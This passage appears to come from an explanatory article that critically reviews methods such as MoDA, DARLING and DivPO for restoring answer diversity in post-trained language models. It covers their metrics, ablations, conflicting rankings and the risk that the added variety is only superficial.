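| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 → 0.39 | 4.80 → 6.17 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.41 → 0.52 | 4.14 → 2.70 |

Variety rose in all four cases, but quality fell sharply in two of them. The paper's claim that MoDA beats every alternative on both diversity and quality is based on a different comparison, which measured diversity on answers to Infinity-Chat prompts with roles and quality as accuracy on seven general benchmarks without roles. The benchmark results show that the model kept its ordinary abilities, but they don't show that the varied answers were good.

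Some gains are also suspiciously large. On Infinity-Chat prompts, the distance between answers from Qwen3 with reasoning rose from 0.14 to 0.91. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.11, or a distance of 0.89, between answers to unrelated prompts. They used a different embedding model, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But answers to the same question should share a topic, so a distance this large suggests that some were off topic.

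Gains were much smaller on a measure less similar to the training reward. Averaged over four benchmarks, the diversity of Qwen3's answers without reasoning rose by 156% when measured by embedding distance, but by 13% when measured by a classifier that predicts whether answers are logically equivalent. The classifier's scale may be less sensitive, and it also uses embeddings. A plain count is easier to trust, and MoDA raised the number of different shades of blue in 100 answers from about 18 to 40.

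The paper's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, help to separate the causes of the gain in variety. Training with roles but only a quality reward gave less variety than adding roles to the untrained model's prompt. Training with only a diversity reward gave the most variety, but accuracy collapsed when the model answered in its roles. Numbered roles alone therefore can't account for the gain, and the quality threshold is needed even if it doesn't always protect quality.

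Rankings of the methods also differ between papers. Li and colleagues found DARLING better than DivPO on both quality and diversity. *Forty Shades of Blue* compared the two methods on Qwen3 and found that DivPO had higher benchmark accuracy, while the more diverse method depended on the task. DivPO had the greater embedding distance on Infinity-Chat and *NoveltyBench* prompts. One version of DARLING was more diverse on average across four benchmarks, mainly because of a task that involved proposing new scientific papers, where its quality score was much lower than DivPO's. Each paper reports that its own new method is best. The models and training data differ, so both rankings may be correct, but a developer couldn't safely choose a method from one paper's results.

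### Whether the new variety is superficial

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, objects that most tests of these remedies use lexical or embedding measures. It examines two features of stories that such measures may miss: the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls) and the type of opening. Diversity in both collapsed even in models trained with methods meant to preserve it. Its preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies hidden preferences in the reward.

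The objection is plausible because a model can increase embedding distance by changing the setting, the topic or the names. A story about a sailor and one about a software engineer may have distant embeddings and still both open with a sensory description, pass through a crisis and end in quiet hope. If the reward model gives slightly higher scores to stories with that structure, a diversity reward that doesn't detect it won't stop training from making every story follow it.

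*Forty Shades of Blue* gives a small example of a similar pattern. When asked for a well-received book, the original Qwen3 gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After MoDA training, the six roles gave six different books, but four of the titles were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The answers are more varied, but a count of different books would miss the repetition of "night" in their titles.

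These methods still have some value despite the uniform arcs and openings. A user who wants a book recommendation benefits from six titles even if four of them contain the word "night". For stories, though, an improvement on one measure doesn't show that a model has regained the variety of its base model. A stronger test would compare arcs and openings in the base model's stories, human stories and stories from each remedy, using features not used in training. This objection applies less to the mathematics results for verbalized sampling and DARLING, because varied wording alone would not have helped models solve more problems.
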